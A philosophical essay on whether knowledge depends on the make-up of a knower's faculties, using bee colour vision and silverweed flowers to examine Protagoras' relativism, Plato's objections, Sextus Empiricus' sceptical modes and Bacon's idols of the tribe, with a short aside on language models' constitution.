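# Whether human knowledge depends on the make-up of our faculties, and how we can judge minds unlike our own

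## What it means to say that knowledge depends on our faculties

Since ancient Greece, philosophers have argued about whether people know the world as it is or only as human senses and understanding present it. The question is whether our knowledge depends on our faculties, the capacities by which a mind gets or handles information, such as sight, hearing, memory and reasoning. It also matters for other minds, because a creature with different faculties might know different things from us, or know the same things differently.

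The flower of silverweed (*Potentilla anserina*) looks uniformly yellow to a person, but to a bee it has a pattern. *Bees, flowers and UV* (Lunau, Camargo and Ren, 2025) explains that bees are sensitive to ultraviolet light and people are not, that people are more sensitive to red, and that both are sensitive to blue and green. The outer part of a silverweed flower reflects ultraviolet and the centre absorbs it, which botanists call a UV bull's eye. Ultraviolet is one ingredient of the bee's colour vision, as blue is of ours, so the bee sees the centre and the edge as two different colours. It does not see our yellow flower with an ultraviolet mark laid over it, though even researchers sometimes describe it that way.

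The common claim that bees cannot see red is nearly right. Most bees have three kinds of colour receptor, which respond most strongly at wavelengths of about 340, 430 and 540 nanometres (ultraviolet, blue and green), while people see light as red from about 600 nanometres upward. According to *Why Are So Many Bird Flowers Red?*, however, red light of up to 650 nanometres still stimulates the bee's green receptor if it is strong enough. A bee can therefore perceive a red flower, but it cannot easily tell the flower from green leaves by colour and has to rely mostly on a difference in brightness.

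### Four claims

"Knowledge depends on our faculties" can mean at least four things. The working division used here has names coined for convenience, and none of the philosophers discussed below drew it in this form.

The *selection claim* is that our faculties fix which features of the world we can register. People do not register the bull's eye; bees do. (The biologist Jakob von Uexküll had a word, *Umwelt*, for the part of its surroundings that an organism can sense and act on.)

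The *contribution claim* is that our faculties add something to what we register. A yellow petal absorbs blue light and reflects green and red. On this claim, the yellow we see is our visual system's response to that mixture, and nothing in the petal resembles it. Writing about bees, Lunau and colleagues make the related point that a graph of the light a petal reflects can make colour look like an inherent property of the flower, when colour exists in the eye of the beholder. The current model of bee colour vision assumes that the receptors adapt to whatever lies behind the flower. If so, the colour a bee sees depends partly on the background, such as leaves.

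The *ignorance claim* is that we cannot know things as they are apart from our faculties. If it is true, the person and the bee each know only how the flower affects them.

The *relative-truth claim* is different, and perhaps stronger: what is true is true only for a knower, or for knowers of a given kind. "The petals are one colour throughout" would be true for people and false for bees, with no further fact about which of them was right.

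It is tempting to slide from each of these to the next. None of the steps is valid.

A faculty can filter out some features of a thing without adding any of its own. For example, someone who looks at silverweed and judges that its petals have no pattern is mistaken, but not because the eye added something. The eye failed to pass on a difference in the petals, and the person concluded that there was none.

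Even if the yellow is our own addition, we may still be able to know the flower by working out what we added and allowing for it. John Stuart Mill, in *An Examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* (1865), compares this to having eyes that produce false colours, as a cheap lens does. We would see colours that came from our eyes as well as colours that came from the objects, but we would still be seeing the objects. People have gone some way towards making this correction for flowers. A spectrophotometer measures how much light a petal reflects at each wavelength, on a scale from a black standard to a white one, and a modified camera records the bull's eye in shades of grey.

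A defender of the ignorance claim will reply that we read the instrument and look at the photograph with the same eyes and understanding as before. This is true, but the reply also needs the premise that our faculties add something to everything we register, or that we cannot separate what they add from the rest. Neither premise follows from the contribution claim, and most of the dispute is about whether either can be supported in some other way.

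The claim that we are ignorant of what things are really like comes close to conflicting with the claim that truth is relative. According to Mill, most people who say that our knowledge is relative believe in a real universe of "things in themselves", meaning things considered apart from the way any knower like us perceives them. On this view, these things cause our impressions, but we never learn what they are like. We can be ignorant in this way only if some truth about a thing, such as a flower, holds whether or not anybody can discover it. If all truth were truth for somebody, there would be nothing left for us to be ignorant of.

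The flower example also supports the relative-truth claim less than it first seems to. The statement "Silverweed looks plain to people and patterned to bees" is true, and we don't need to add that it is true "for people" or "for bees". It describes a fact about the petals and the two kinds of eye. A defender of relative truth has to argue that this statement, too, is true only for some knowers, and differences in colour vision do not show that.

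The claims are also independent in the other direction. A creature with receptors for every wavelength would escape selection, at least for light, but might still see colours of its own making. A philosopher could deny that our faculties add anything and still accept the claim of ignorance, because the senses deliver only the effects that things have on us. Mill, setting out this view, grants that two or three more senses would give us new sensations and new marks by which to recognise familiar things. We would then know more relations between things and ourselves, but no more about what the things are in themselves.

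The selection claim and the ignorance claim also call for different kinds of evidence. Experiments can test claims about selection and show them to be wrong. Lunau and colleagues, for example, criticise a popular book that presents photographs of glowing flowers under the title "What the bees see". The photographer lit the flowers with ultraviolet in the dark and recorded the visible light that their pigments gave off in response, with exposures more than a hundred times longer than sunlight requires. Bees are not active in such conditions, and the pictures leave out the reflected ultraviolet that bees do see. It is hard to think of an experiment that could refute the ignorance claim, because its result would also reach us through our faculties. Nineteenth-century writers did not separate the two kinds of question as sharply as philosophers now do. Alan Ryan, in *Mill on Hamilton's Philosophy*,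 observes that Mill and Hamilton treated Kant's work as a contribution to psychology.

### Constitution, opinion and culture

All four claims concern a knower's *constitution*, meaning the make-up of its faculties, which it shares with others of its species or type of system. The bee's three evenly spaced receptors are a good example, because a bee doesn't owe its sight of the bull's eye to anything in its own history. *The role of colour patterns for the recognition of flowers by bees* describes the receptors as a highly conserved pattern among hymenopteran insects, the order that includes bees, wasps and ants.

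Bees with identical receptors can differ in what they have learned. *Honeybees (Apis mellifera) Learn Color Discriminations via Differential Conditioning* notes that individual honeybees tend to keep to one type of flower for as long as they can easily tell it apart. Two bees from one hive may therefore ignore each other's flowers.

The same distinction applies to people. Two gardeners may disagree about whether silverweed is pretty, which is a difference of opinion, and speakers of two languages may put the border between yellow and orange in different places, which is a difference of culture. Argument can change an opinion, and a learner can pick up another language's colour words, but neither argument nor learning can give a person an ultraviolet receptor. The boundary is a little rough, since some colour-blind people lack a receptor that most humans have. Even so, much of what people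 call relativism concerns cultures or individuals, and someone can reject all of that and still hold that human knowledge depends on the human constitution.

### "The relativity of human knowledge"

In the nineteenth century the doctrine was called "the relativity of human knowledge". Mill says that "others" used the phrase too, but he and his readers associated it mainly with Sir William Hamilton, professor of logic and metaphysics at Edinburgh. In *Philosophy of Sir William Hamilton*, an American collection of 1853, Hamilton urged that anyone who hopes to know anything else must study the human faculties "in their extent and in their limitations", and he described his own philosophy as a discipline of humility. Mill objected that Hamilton had not consistently held the doctrine. *A Re-examination of Sir William Hamilton's Philosophy* calls this criticism hugely influential and recounts the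 rapid fall of Hamilton's reputation, which had been very high.

Hamilton thought that the idea he was naming was old. An appendix to his *Discussions on philosophy and literature, education and university reform* collects "philosophical testimonies" to the limits of our knowledge, and he claimed a long line of authorities, including Protagoras, Francis Bacon and Immanuel Kant. Protagoras, who taught in the fifth century BC that man is the measure of all things, held the relative-truth claim. Bacon, who compared the human understanding to an uneven mirror that mixes its own nature with the nature of things, held the contribution claim. Kant held both the contribution claim and the ignorance claim, because he thought that the mind supplies space and time and that things in themselves remain unknown to us.

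These are three different claims. Bacon believed that a better method of inquiry could correct for the mind's distortions, so he did not need the ignorance claim. Kant held that space and time belong to the way all human beings perceive, which rules out a truth that varies from one person to the next. If whatever seems so to Protagoras is true for him, it is hard to see what he could be ignorant of.

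Bacon's position is probably the nearest of the three to ordinary opinion. George Grote, in *Review of the Work of Mr John Stuart Mill* (1866), wrote that most philosophers and most other people think we know things partly as they are in themselves and partly as they are in relation to us. Mill complained that "relativity" was vague enough to cover everything from a fundamental truth to a truism. Some of his contemporaries, including Alexander Bain, used it for another idea, that we know a thing only by its difference from other things. The fact that many famous philosophers called knowledge "relative" is therefore weak evidence that they shared any particular view.

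### Three questions about an unlike mind

When we study another mind, both its make-up and ours matter, because we use our own faculties to study it. We can ask what the other mind can do, how it works inside, and what, if anything, its experience is like. The example of the bee shows why these questions need separate answers.

To find out what a bee can do, researchers train it to feed at artificial flowers of one colour and watch how well it finds them again. Bees trained on red take longer than bees trained on other colours. To find out how the bee works inside, researchers study its receptors and nerve cells, including colour-opponent neurons, which compare the signals from different receptors. *The role of colour patterns for the recognition of flowers by bees* reports that these neurons code for far more colours than flowers display, which researchers could not learn by counting the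 flowers a bee visits.

Neither inquiry shows what silverweed looks like to the bee. Lunau and colleagues describe "false colour" photographs, which translate the bee's range of light into ours. One recipe prints ultraviolet as blue, blue as green and green as red, and discards red. The outer part of a silverweed flower reflects ultraviolet and green, so it should come out purplish, with a red centre. Another recipe keeps blue and green as they are and prints ultraviolet as red, which should give a yellowish flower with a green centre. The two pictures look very different to us, but they carry the same information about which parts of the flower a bee can tell apart. The bee's receptors and behaviour give us no reason to call either picture the bee's own view, supposing that a bee has a view in that sense.

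We can ask the same questions about a machine, although people disagree about whether the one about experience applies. An *artificial network* is a computer program made of many simple units, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes a number on. Training adjusts the strength of the connections between units over many examples to improve the network's output. A *language model* is a network trained to predict text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. A *representation* is a state inside a brain or machine that stands for something. In the bee, it might be a pattern of activity in nerve cells when a petal comes into view, and in a network it is the pattern of numbers that an input produces.

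Networks have constitutions too, since every copy of a given model has the same connections and takes in the same kinds of input. A language model that receives only text can learn about silverweed only from what people have written about it. Ordinary photographs come from cameras built to suit human eyes, and recording ultraviolet takes a modified camera with a special lens and filter. A network that learns from ordinary photographs would therefore miss the bull's eye just as we do, even if its inner workings were very different from ours.

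## Protagoras and truth relative to the knower

Protagoras of Abdera, a travelling teacher of argument and public speaking who died around 420 BC, gave the relative-truth claim its best-known form. Little survives of his book *Truth* except its opening claim that "man is the measure of all things". The most important ancient discussion of that claim is in the *Theaetetus* (1921, translated by Harold North Fowler) by Plato, an opponent of Protagoras. The dialogue is set some twenty years after Protagoras' death, and in it Socrates asks a boy called Theaetetus what knowledge is. The boy answers that it is perception, and Socrates replies that Protagoras held the same view in different words.

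Protagoras went on to call man the measure of the existence of things that are and of the non-existence of things that are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Protagoras* (2020), he meant that a person who finds the wind warm is the measure of whether it is warm, but not of whether there is a wind. On this reading, his claim is more modest than it sounds, because it doesn't imply that human beings decide what exists.

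Socrates gives the example of a wind that blows on two people, one of whom feels cold while the other does not. On his account, Protagoras would say that the wind is cold for the person who feels cold and not cold for the other. Most of us would say instead that one of them is mistaken, or that the wind merely feels different to each.

Socrates then supports this with a theory of perception. He says that the white we see comes into being when an eye and an object meet, at the same moment as the seeing of it, and that it is neither inside the eye nor outside it. In *Relativism and Self-Refutation in the Theaetetus* (2009), Erginel explains that, on this theory, every meeting produces its own quality, so two people who seem to disagree about the wind are talking about two different things. They therefore don't contradict each other, and neither can be wrong.

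This is an extreme form of the contribution claim, and someone could accept it only for heat and colour. But Protagoras's "all things" covers opinions of every sort, including opinions about which laws are just and which philosophers are right. Erginel therefore states the full doctrine as an equivalence: a proposition is true for a person if and only if that person believes it. The "only if" rules out truths that hold for someone who has never thought of them.

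### Each person, or humankind?

"Man" translates the Greek *anthropos*, "human being", and it is unclear whether Protagoras meant each human being or human beings as a kind. If he meant the kind, truth would depend on the human constitution, and two people in the same wind would be a poor illustration of this, since they have the same constitution.

The evidence for the individual reading comes mostly from Plato's text. Socrates explains the sentence by saying that things are for me as they appear to me, and for you as they appear to you, "you and I being man". Later, speaking as Protagoras, he says that "each one of us is the measure". Aristotle and the sceptic Sextus Empiricus read the sentence the same way, but their readings are weaker evidence than they look because much of the later testimony about Protagoras seems to depend on Plato.

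The case for the other reading starts from the suspicion that Plato did not report Protagoras faithfully. *Two Portraits of Protagoras in Plato* (Duque, 2022) argues that the Socrates of the *Theaetetus* deliberately caricatures Protagoras. On this view, Plato added the explanation about "you and me" himself. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Protagoras is a speaker and uses "human" as the name of a kind. He tells a myth in which the gods have the powers of survival shared out among the species, and humans are left with none until Prometheus steals fire for them. Duque also points out a third possibility in the *Theaetetus*, where Socrates defends Protagoras by making whole cities the measure of what is right for them.

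Duque's evidence shows that Protagoras could talk about humankind, but not that he did so in this sentence. The sentence opened a public performance, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that some of the sentence's ambiguity may have been intentional. Whatever Protagoras meant, Plato mainly attacks the individual version.

### The pig and the baboon

Socrates first objects that Protagoras might as well have begun his book by calling a pig, a baboon or some stranger creature with sensations the measure of all things. That opening would have shown the readers who honoured him like a god for his wisdom that he was no wiser than a tadpole. Socrates asks why, in that case, anyone should pay Protagoras for lessons.

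Socrates answers the joke about fees on Protagoras' behalf by distinguishing wisdom from truth. Food tastes bitter to a sick man and pleasant to a healthy one. Neither is mistaken, but the healthy man's condition is better. A doctor uses drugs to change the worse condition into the better, and a teacher does the same with words. The resulting appearances are better but "in no wise truer". So even if a tadpole is as good a measure as Protagoras, it still can't teach anyone.

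The question about the pig is harder to dismiss, especially for anyone who reads "man" as humankind. If human beings are measures because they perceive, then pigs are measures too. A defender of the species reading can accept this and say that human beings are the measure of what is true for human beings, and pigs of what is true for pigs. So far, the objection only makes the doctrine more general, turning it into the relative-truth claim about constitutions, under which silverweed petals are plain for us and patterned for bees.

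But the reason for making the claim more general also applies within a species. Things appear differently to creatures with different faculties, but also to a sick man and a healthy one, and to the same man on different days. If a difference in how things appear is enough to make a difference in what is true, there is no special reason to make truth relative to the human species as a whole. Duque notices that Socrates' theory of perception describes what happens to *an eye*, in the singular, and that one of the objections in the dialogue depends on this. In that objection, someone looks at a cloak with one eye covered, and the question is whether he sees it. A strict follower of the theory might have to say that there are two perceivers.

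To avoid making truth relative to each person, the defender of the species reading must say that a sick man tastes things wrongly and that healthy human taste is the standard. This is sensible, but it implies that human perception can be wrong and that other people can correct it. The defender must then explain why nothing could ever correct the whole species in the same way.

### Does the doctrine refute itself?

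The best-known argument against Protagoras turns his doctrine on itself. Democritus, who came from the same city, apparently used a version of it first. Plato's version runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever anybody believes is true.
2. Most people believe that Protagoras' doctrine is false.
3. So Protagoras must grant that their belief is true.
4. So he must grant that his own doctrine is false.
5. His opponents do not grant that they are wrong, and he must accept that this belief of theirs is true as well.
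6. So everybody disputes the doctrine, including Protagoras, and it is true for nobody.

Protagoras held that whatever anybody believes is true *for that person*, so step 1 misstates his doctrine. Socrates states it correctly shortly before the argument begins. He even asks whether an opinion of Theodorus, a mathematician and friend of Protagoras who has taken over from the boy, could be true for Theodorus and false for the "myriads" who reject it. But the words "for them" are missing from step 3. The qualification returns at step 6, where the doctrine is true "for nobody". If we restore it throughout, step 3 becomes "their belief is true for them", and it follows only that the doctrine is false for them.

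Suppose Ruth accepts the doctrine and Tom rejects it because he thinks people, himself included, are often simply wrong. Ruth has to grant that the doctrine is false for Tom, but she can add that it is true for her. This seems to be no more of a problem for her than if Tom felt cold and she did not.

Erginel describes how scholars have divided over the missing words. Gregory Vlastos thought that Plato left them out by accident and so spoiled his own argument. Myles Burnyeat could not believe this of a writer who had been so careful about them until then, and in 1976 he defended the argument with the words put back. His defence depends on what "true for Tom" means. If it meant only that Tom believes something, the doctrine would be the triviality that people believe what they believe. Burnyeat takes Protagoras to mean that each of us lives in a private world, in which things are as we believe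 them to be. If the doctrine is not true for Tom, it does not hold of his beliefs, and he has no such world. But Ruth's doctrine was about everybody, so it is false if Tom is an exception.

Critics reply that Burnyeat has confused what is true *in* Tom's world with what is true *of* it. In a novel's story, it may be true that none of the characters is fictional, but it does not follow that they are real people. Similarly, Ruth can say that beliefs are often false in Tom's world, even though it is a private world made by his beliefs. Chappell gave a reply of this kind in 1995, arguing that Protagoras can hold that all appearances are relative without holding that they must appear relative to the people who have them.

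Chappell took the other side in 2006, arguing that if Protagoras explains what truth *is* by saying that it is truth for someone, he cannot object when we replace "true for Tom" with plain "true". Erginel rejects this argument, I think rightly, although he wants Plato's case against Protagoras to succeed.

 The word "true" in the new conclusion would mean only "true for someone", and Ruth has already granted that much.

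Erginel offers a dilemma instead. Either the doctrine is true without qualification, or it is true only for those who believe it.

If the doctrine is true without qualification, then it is true and also false for Tom, and "false for Tom" begins to look as if it means only that Tom disagrees. Ruth might avoid this by exempting the doctrine from itself, but she would then have to exempt countless other statements. For example, "The wind is cold for Socrates if and only if he believes that it is" would also be true whatever anyone thought, so man would not be the measure of it or of any other statement of the same form.

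Suppose instead that the doctrine is true only for those who believe it. Then it should have the same standing as its denial, since each is true in some private worlds and false in others. But that description already assumes that private worlds exist and that some belong to people who wrongly deny the doctrine, so Ruth has treated her own view as simply true while claiming not to.

The dilemma is a good one, but Ruth can escape it by giving something up. If she exempts the doctrine and the statements that follow from it, she no longer holds that *all* truth is relative, but she can still hold that the truth about winds, wines and laws is relative. If she exempts nothing, she can decline to argue and say that she is only trying to change how things appear to Tom, as Protagoras thought a wise man should, but then Tom has no reason to listen. Mi-Kyoung Lee concludes that Plato shows only that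 Protagoras must withdraw the claim as he first made it. Erginel finds this reading disappointing, but Lee's conclusion seems about right.

### Tomorrow's fever

After the self-refutation argument, Socrates allows Protagoras to retreat, suggesting that the doctrine might stand most firmly for qualities such as hot, dry and sweet, while in matters of health one person may know better than another. Keeling (2020), in *Plato, Protagoras, and Predictions*, explains that this is a natural position to retreat to because the earlier argument concerned beliefs about the doctrine itself and did not show that anyone can be wrong about whether a wine is sweet.

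Socrates next argues against this position using judgments about the future. An ordinary man thinks he is going to have a fever, and a doctor thinks he is not. Socrates offers the relativist answer, that the man will become feverish for himself but not for the doctor, and Theodorus calls it ridiculous. Socrates adds that a farmer can judge better than a lyre-player whether a wine will be sweet, and a musician can judge better than a gymnastics teacher what will sound in tune, even to the gymnastics teacher. Before a banquet, the cook can judge better than a guest who cannot cook how much the guests will enjoy it. Protagoras himself claimed to know better than anyone which speeches would persuade a court, and charged a high fee on that basis.

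Theodorus does not explain why the relativist answer is ridiculous. Keeling shows that the argument works with "for him" left in, though Plato may seem to have dropped it again. The doctor and the patient are both predicting how things will be *for the patient*. Suppose that on Monday the patient believes he will feel burning hot on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he feels cool. By his own measure on Tuesday, his Monday belief was false, regardless of how the doctor feels or how hot the patient "really" is.

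The doctor may have made her prediction come true by persuading him on Monday night that he would be well, but his belief on Monday morning was still false. Keeling works through the same possibility with a wine expert and a drinker, and concludes that Protagoras must give up either the claim that there are experts or the claim that everybody's predictions about their own experience are true. An expert can correct those predictions only if some of them are false.

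Protagoras can avoid admitting false beliefs in one way. On the theory that Socrates supplied for him, everything is always changing, so the man on Monday and the man on Tuesday are different people. It was true for Monday's man that Tuesday would be hot, and it is true for Tuesday's man that it is cool. Burnyeat raised this possibility without endorsing it. It is consistent, but it means that nobody can ever be surprised, because nobody exists long enough to find out that he was wrong. It also means that a doctor cannot predict how the same patient will feel tomorrow, so Protagoras would not have the expertise he was selling.

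Another reply is that Plato relies on an objective standard of what is good for people, which Protagoras would reject. Keeling answers that the examples do not need such a standard. The drinker can decide for himself whether the wine tastes better, but the expert must still know more than the drinker does about what that decision will be.

### How much survives

The argument from predictions is stronger than the self-refutation argument. A relativist can resist the self-refutation argument by insisting that a claim is true "for Tom" and accepting that it may be true for no one else. Adding "for the patient" does not save a patient's mistaken prediction about his fever, because his own later experience refutes it. Chappell called the argument from predictions Plato's best argument against Protagoras, and David Sedley called it the "decisive knockout blow".

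Socrates admits that the argument does not apply to every belief. He says it is harder, and may be impossible, to show that people are wrong about what they feel at the moment. The argument also does not cover what a city counts as just, though it does cover the city's beliefs about which laws will benefit it, because those are predictions.

The species version of the claim withstands objections better than the individual one. If the measure is humankind rather than each person, Protagoras need not grant that Tom's opinion is true. The mistaken patient is not a difficulty either, since people can later discover, using their human faculties, that the patient was wrong. Erginel's dilemma still applies, because we can ask whether "truth is relative to a species" is itself true only for human beings, and so does the objection about the pig. But refuting the species version requires arguments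 aimed at it, such as those Edmund Husserl published in 1900.

Neither of Plato's two main arguments refutes the other three claims, because none of those claims implies that everybody's beliefs are true. A creature whose faculties register only some features of the world should expect its predictions to fail whenever the features it misses affect the outcome. The arguments don't refute the contribution claim either. Even if sweetness came entirely from the tongue, a farmer could still know better than a lyre-player which wine will taste sweet. Francis Bacon held the contribution claim but denied that human sense is the measure of things.

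This doesn't refute the ignorance claim either, since the doctor needs to know only how the patient will feel, which she could know without knowing what heat is in itself. Protagoras seems to have admitted some ignorance himself. He began another of his books by saying that he could not know whether the gods exist, because the matter is obscure and human life is short. This is an odd thing to regret on the strict version of the measure doctrine, because while he had no opinion about the gods, there was no truth about them for him to miss.

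## Animals with different senses, and whether their bias can be corrected

Xenophanes of Colophon, a travelling poet born around 570 BC, noticed that people imagine gods who look like themselves. In the fragments translated in *Xenophanes of Colophon*, Ethiopians give their gods snub noses and dark skin, and Thracians give theirs grey eyes and red hair. He also says that if horses and oxen had hands and could draw, horses would draw gods like horses, and oxen gods like oxen.

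A traveller who had met both Ethiopians and Thracians could learn to discount what each said about the gods' noses. Xenophanes' example of horses that would draw gods like horses is harder to dismiss, because horses differ in constitution from all humans, so the criticism applies to humankind in general. The example doesn't prove that the gods lack human bodies. But if people would have imagined human gods whatever the gods were like, the fact that they do so is no evidence that the gods have human bodies.

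Xenophanes wrote that no man has seen the clear truth about the gods, and that even someone who happened to state it exactly would not know that he had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Xenophanes*, ancient sceptics called him their founder because of these lines. But *A Systematic Xenophanes* (2013) contrasts them with a more optimistic fragment, in which people who keep inquiring find out better in time. Xenophanes himself inquired into the rainbow, which his audience knew as the goddess Iris, and said it was a cloud. His own greatest god is unlike mortals in body and in thought, but it still sees, hears and thinks, so he seems to have corrected the human picture of the gods' bodies more thoroughly than that of their minds.

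Someone who suspects that the whole species shares a bias can stop judging, as the later Greek sceptics did, or try to correct the bias, as Francis Bacon did.

### The first sceptical mode

Sextus Empiricus, a Greek sceptic who probably lived in the second or third century AD, used the differences between animals in a much more general argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014) explains that sceptics of his school, the Pyrrhonists, had a skill instead of a doctrine. For any argument about how things really are, they could find an equally convincing one on the other side, and they then suspended judgement. They had ten "modes", or patterns of argument, for doing this, which Aenesidemus probably put in order in the first century BC, according to *Aenesidemus (1st Century BCE)*. The first mode runs roughly as follows:

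1. Animals differ in their bodies, and especially in their sense organs.
2. So the same things appear differently to different animals.
3. We cannot prefer our own appearances to theirs, because we are a party to the dispute and any proof we gave would be one more thing that appears to us.
4. So we can say how a thing appears to us, but we should suspend judgement about what it is really like.

Sextus spends most of his effort on the second premise. In the translation in *Sextus Empiricus and Greek Scepticism*, he often reasons from human experience to that of animals. Things look long and narrow when we press an eyeball from the side, so goats and cats, which have long pupils, probably see different shapes from us. Food tastes bitter when a fever dries the tongue, so animals whose tongues are always dry probably taste it differently too. He also argues from what animals seek and avoid. People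 enjoy the smell of myrrh, which bees cannot bear. Sea water is unpleasant and poisonous to people but agreeable to fish, and hemlock fattens quails.

Some of Sextus's argument is wrong or irrelevant. Pressing the eye distorts what we see because it deforms the eye, whereas a narrow pupil mainly changes how much light gets in and how much of the scene is in focus. Hemlock affects quails and humans differently, but that doesn't show that they perceive it differently. Sextus is still right that different animals perceive the same things differently, and bees seeing a pattern on silverweed that we can't see is better evidence for this than any he had.

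### Do the appearances conflict?

Getting from "things appear differently" to "we should suspend judgement" takes further argument, and Novo Scriptorium's *Ancient Skepticism (Part 4)* (2018) describes two versions of it. On one reading, the appearances are incompatible, so they cannot all be right, and we are in no position to choose between them. On the other, a thing is "really" sweet only if it tastes sweet to every kind of perceiver, and the differences between animals show that nothing does.

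The first reading requires a real conflict, and most of Sextus' examples don't contain one. Sea water can be agreeable to fish and disagreeable to people without either being wrong, just as a coat can be too big for a child and too small for her father.

Shapes are a better case for Sextus, because a coin cannot be both round and oblong. If goats saw round things as tall and narrow, they would misjudge which gaps they could squeeze through, and we could discover the mistake by watching them. A goat that saw everything stretched in the same proportion, including its own body, would not misjudge gaps, but then it would be unclear whether it disagreed with us about anything.

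The second reading avoids this problem, but it needs a premise we have little reason to accept. The same heat melts wax and hardens clay, and nobody concludes that we must suspend judgement about heat. Sextus' own comparisons count against him. He notes that a musician's breath produces a high or a low note in a flute, and that the water a tree absorbs becomes bark in one place and fruit in another. In both cases we know the common cause, and we can study how the flute or the tree changes it.

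Sextus has a good argument against anyone who thinks that sweetness is in the honey itself, just as we taste it. If another animal finds honey bitter, it is hard to see why our taste should be the correct one. This supports the contribution claim, at least for tastes, but not the ignorance claim, since we can still find out what honey contains and how it acts on different tongues.

Sextus's third mode also comes closer to the selection claim. He imagines a person born without sight or hearing, who assumes that things have only the qualities he can touch, taste and smell. An apple might similarly have qualities that we miss because we have only five senses. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to assume that we know all of an apple's qualities, though it gives us no reason to doubt the ones we already perceive.

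### A party to the dispute

Even where appearances do conflict, Sextus has to show that we cannot decide which is correct. He says that we are "involved in the difference" between ourselves and other animals, so we need someone else to judge it rather than being fit to do so ourselves.

We don't let people judge their own cases in court because their wish to win makes their verdicts suspect. But they may still be able to find out the truth. For example, a winemaker who wants to know whether her wine is better than her neighbour's can have someone hide the labels before she tastes them.

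People also judge against themselves, as one of Sextus' own examples shows. He picks the dog, as apparently the most contemptible of animals, and argues that it is no less trustworthy than we are. The philosophers he was attacking already granted that dogs have keener senses than people. One of them, the Stoic Chrysippus, had added that a dog can reason. He said that a hunting dog in effect reasons by elimination when it comes to a meeting of three roads, finds no scent on two of them, and runs down the third without sniffing.

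People can tell that a dog's sense of smell is better than their own, even though they are judging a comparison that includes themselves. Hunters follow the dog along a trail and see with their own eyes that the animal is at the end of it.

Sextus will answer that the hunters' eyes are also the eyes of an animal. He argues that any proof that we should trust human appearances is either apparent to us or not. If it is not, we have no reason to accept it. If it is, it is one more human appearance, and we would be relying on human appearances to show that they can be trusted.

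This is a serious argument, but it no longer has much to do with animals. It would apply equally if humans were the only creatures with senses, because any proof has to appear to whoever accepts it. Sextus Empiricus, in *Outlines of Pyrrhonism*, lists circular reasoning separately among five later modes, along with the two other ways an attempted proof can fail, endless regress and bare assumption. Whether that general argument succeeds does not depend on how animals differ.

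There is also a problem with how Sextus knows his first premise. To compare human beings with bees, he has to know that bees exist and that they fly away from myrrh. If these supposed facts about bees only describe how bees appear to us, then he has set one human view against another, rather than a bee's view of myrrh against a human one.

Sextus has a reply to the charge that he refutes himself. He says that he affirms nothing and only records how things appear to him at the moment, like a chronicler. His opponents are the ones who claim to know about bees. If their claims imply that they know nothing, their position is inconsistent, whether or not Sextus believes any of it.

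The reply is good logic, but the argument's step from differing appearances to general ignorance is weak. Differing appearances show only that things are not always just as they look to us. Bertrand Russell used a similar argument in *An Inquiry into Meaning and Truth* (1940). He said that the belief that things are exactly as they seem leads people to physics, which then shows the belief to be false, so he gave up the belief and kept the physics.

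The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also points out that "we cannot prefer our own appearances" looks like a doctrine, and Pyrrhonists are not supposed to have any. It therefore favours Benjamin Morison's reading, in which each mode produces a pair of matching arguments. In one, honey tastes sweet to healthy people and is therefore sweet. In the other, honey tastes bitter to people with jaundice and is therefore bitter. Anyone who accepts the first argument with no further reason should also accept the second.

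Read this way, the mode is a fair challenge to people who argue from a single appearance. It is a much weaker challenge to someone who can explain both appearances, for instance by describing how an illness alters the sense of taste. To give such explanations, we need a way to find out where our own faculties distort things.

### Bacon's uneven mirror

Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman, thought he had the beginnings of a way to correct such bias. In *The New Organon* (1620), he used the name "idols of the tribe" for errors rooted in human nature that make the understanding an uneven mirror.

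When Bacon says that all our perceptions are *ex analogia hominis*, "relative to man", and not relative to the universe, he means humankind. The context shows this, because he is describing the errors of the whole race, and he deals with each person's own errors in the next paragraph, under the name "idols of the cave". The usual English translation has "the measure of the individual", which can make him sound as if he were talking about Protagoras' individual.

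Bacon admitted that he started close to the sceptics, since he too thought people could not learn much about nature by the methods then in use. But he complained that the sceptics "destroy the authority of the senses and understanding", while he meant to supply aids for them. He compared scholars who rely on unaided thought to workers who try to move an enormous stone column with their bare hands and, when this fails, send for more workers.

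His hopes depended on the idea that human errors follow patterns. Someone who knows that a clock is always ten minutes fast can still work out the time from it, which would be impossible if the clock's error were random.

People tend to suppose there is more order in the world than they find. Bacon's example is the belief that everything in the heavens moves in perfect circles. Johannes Kepler had shown how to correct this error a few years before Bacon wrote. He calculated a circular orbit for Mars and compared it with Tycho Brahe's observations, the best available. They disagreed by up to eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Kepler could have blamed the observations, but he gave up the circle and eventually found that an ellipse fitted. He presumably liked circles as much as anyone, but that preference had no effect on Brahe's measurements.

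People also tend to notice what agrees with an opinion they have adopted and neglect the rest. Bacon tells of a man whose hosts showed him a temple picture of people who had survived a shipwreck after making vows to the gods, and who asked where they had painted the people who made vows and drowned.

Suppose that a hundred shipwrecked sailors make vows and a hundred others do not, and that thirty in each group survive. The vows have made no difference, but the temple can still hang thirty pictures of survivors who made them. More pictures would not help the visitor judge whether vows work. The visitor also needs to know how many sailors made vows and drowned, how many made none and survived, and how many made none and drowned. Bacon thought that positive cases naturally impress the mind more, but that negative cases carry more weight in establishing a general truth. For example, one sailor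 who made a vow and drowned would refute the claim that the gods save everyone who makes one.

Bacon thought the worst hindrance to human understanding was the dullness of the senses, which miss things such as the finer changes in solid bodies. He wrote that instruments for sharpening the senses could not do much, and he put more trust in well-designed experiments, in which people use their senses only to judge the experiment and use the experiment to judge the thing itself. He added that people discover nature's secrets more readily when they interfere with it than when they leave it alone.

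Nobody can feel whether the air in a flask has weight. But if someone balances the flask on a pair of scales and then pumps the air out, that side of the scales goes up. An observer only has to tell which side is higher, and can do so by sight or touch. This partly answers Sextus. The result still has to appear to somebody, but it no longer matters very much what kind of senses that person has.

Sextus could reply that the mind that designs the experiments is the same one Bacon compares to an uneven mirror. Bacon refused to let the accepted ways of reasoning judge his method, because he would not submit to "a tribunal which is itself on trial", and Sextus objects to human beings as judges for the same reason.

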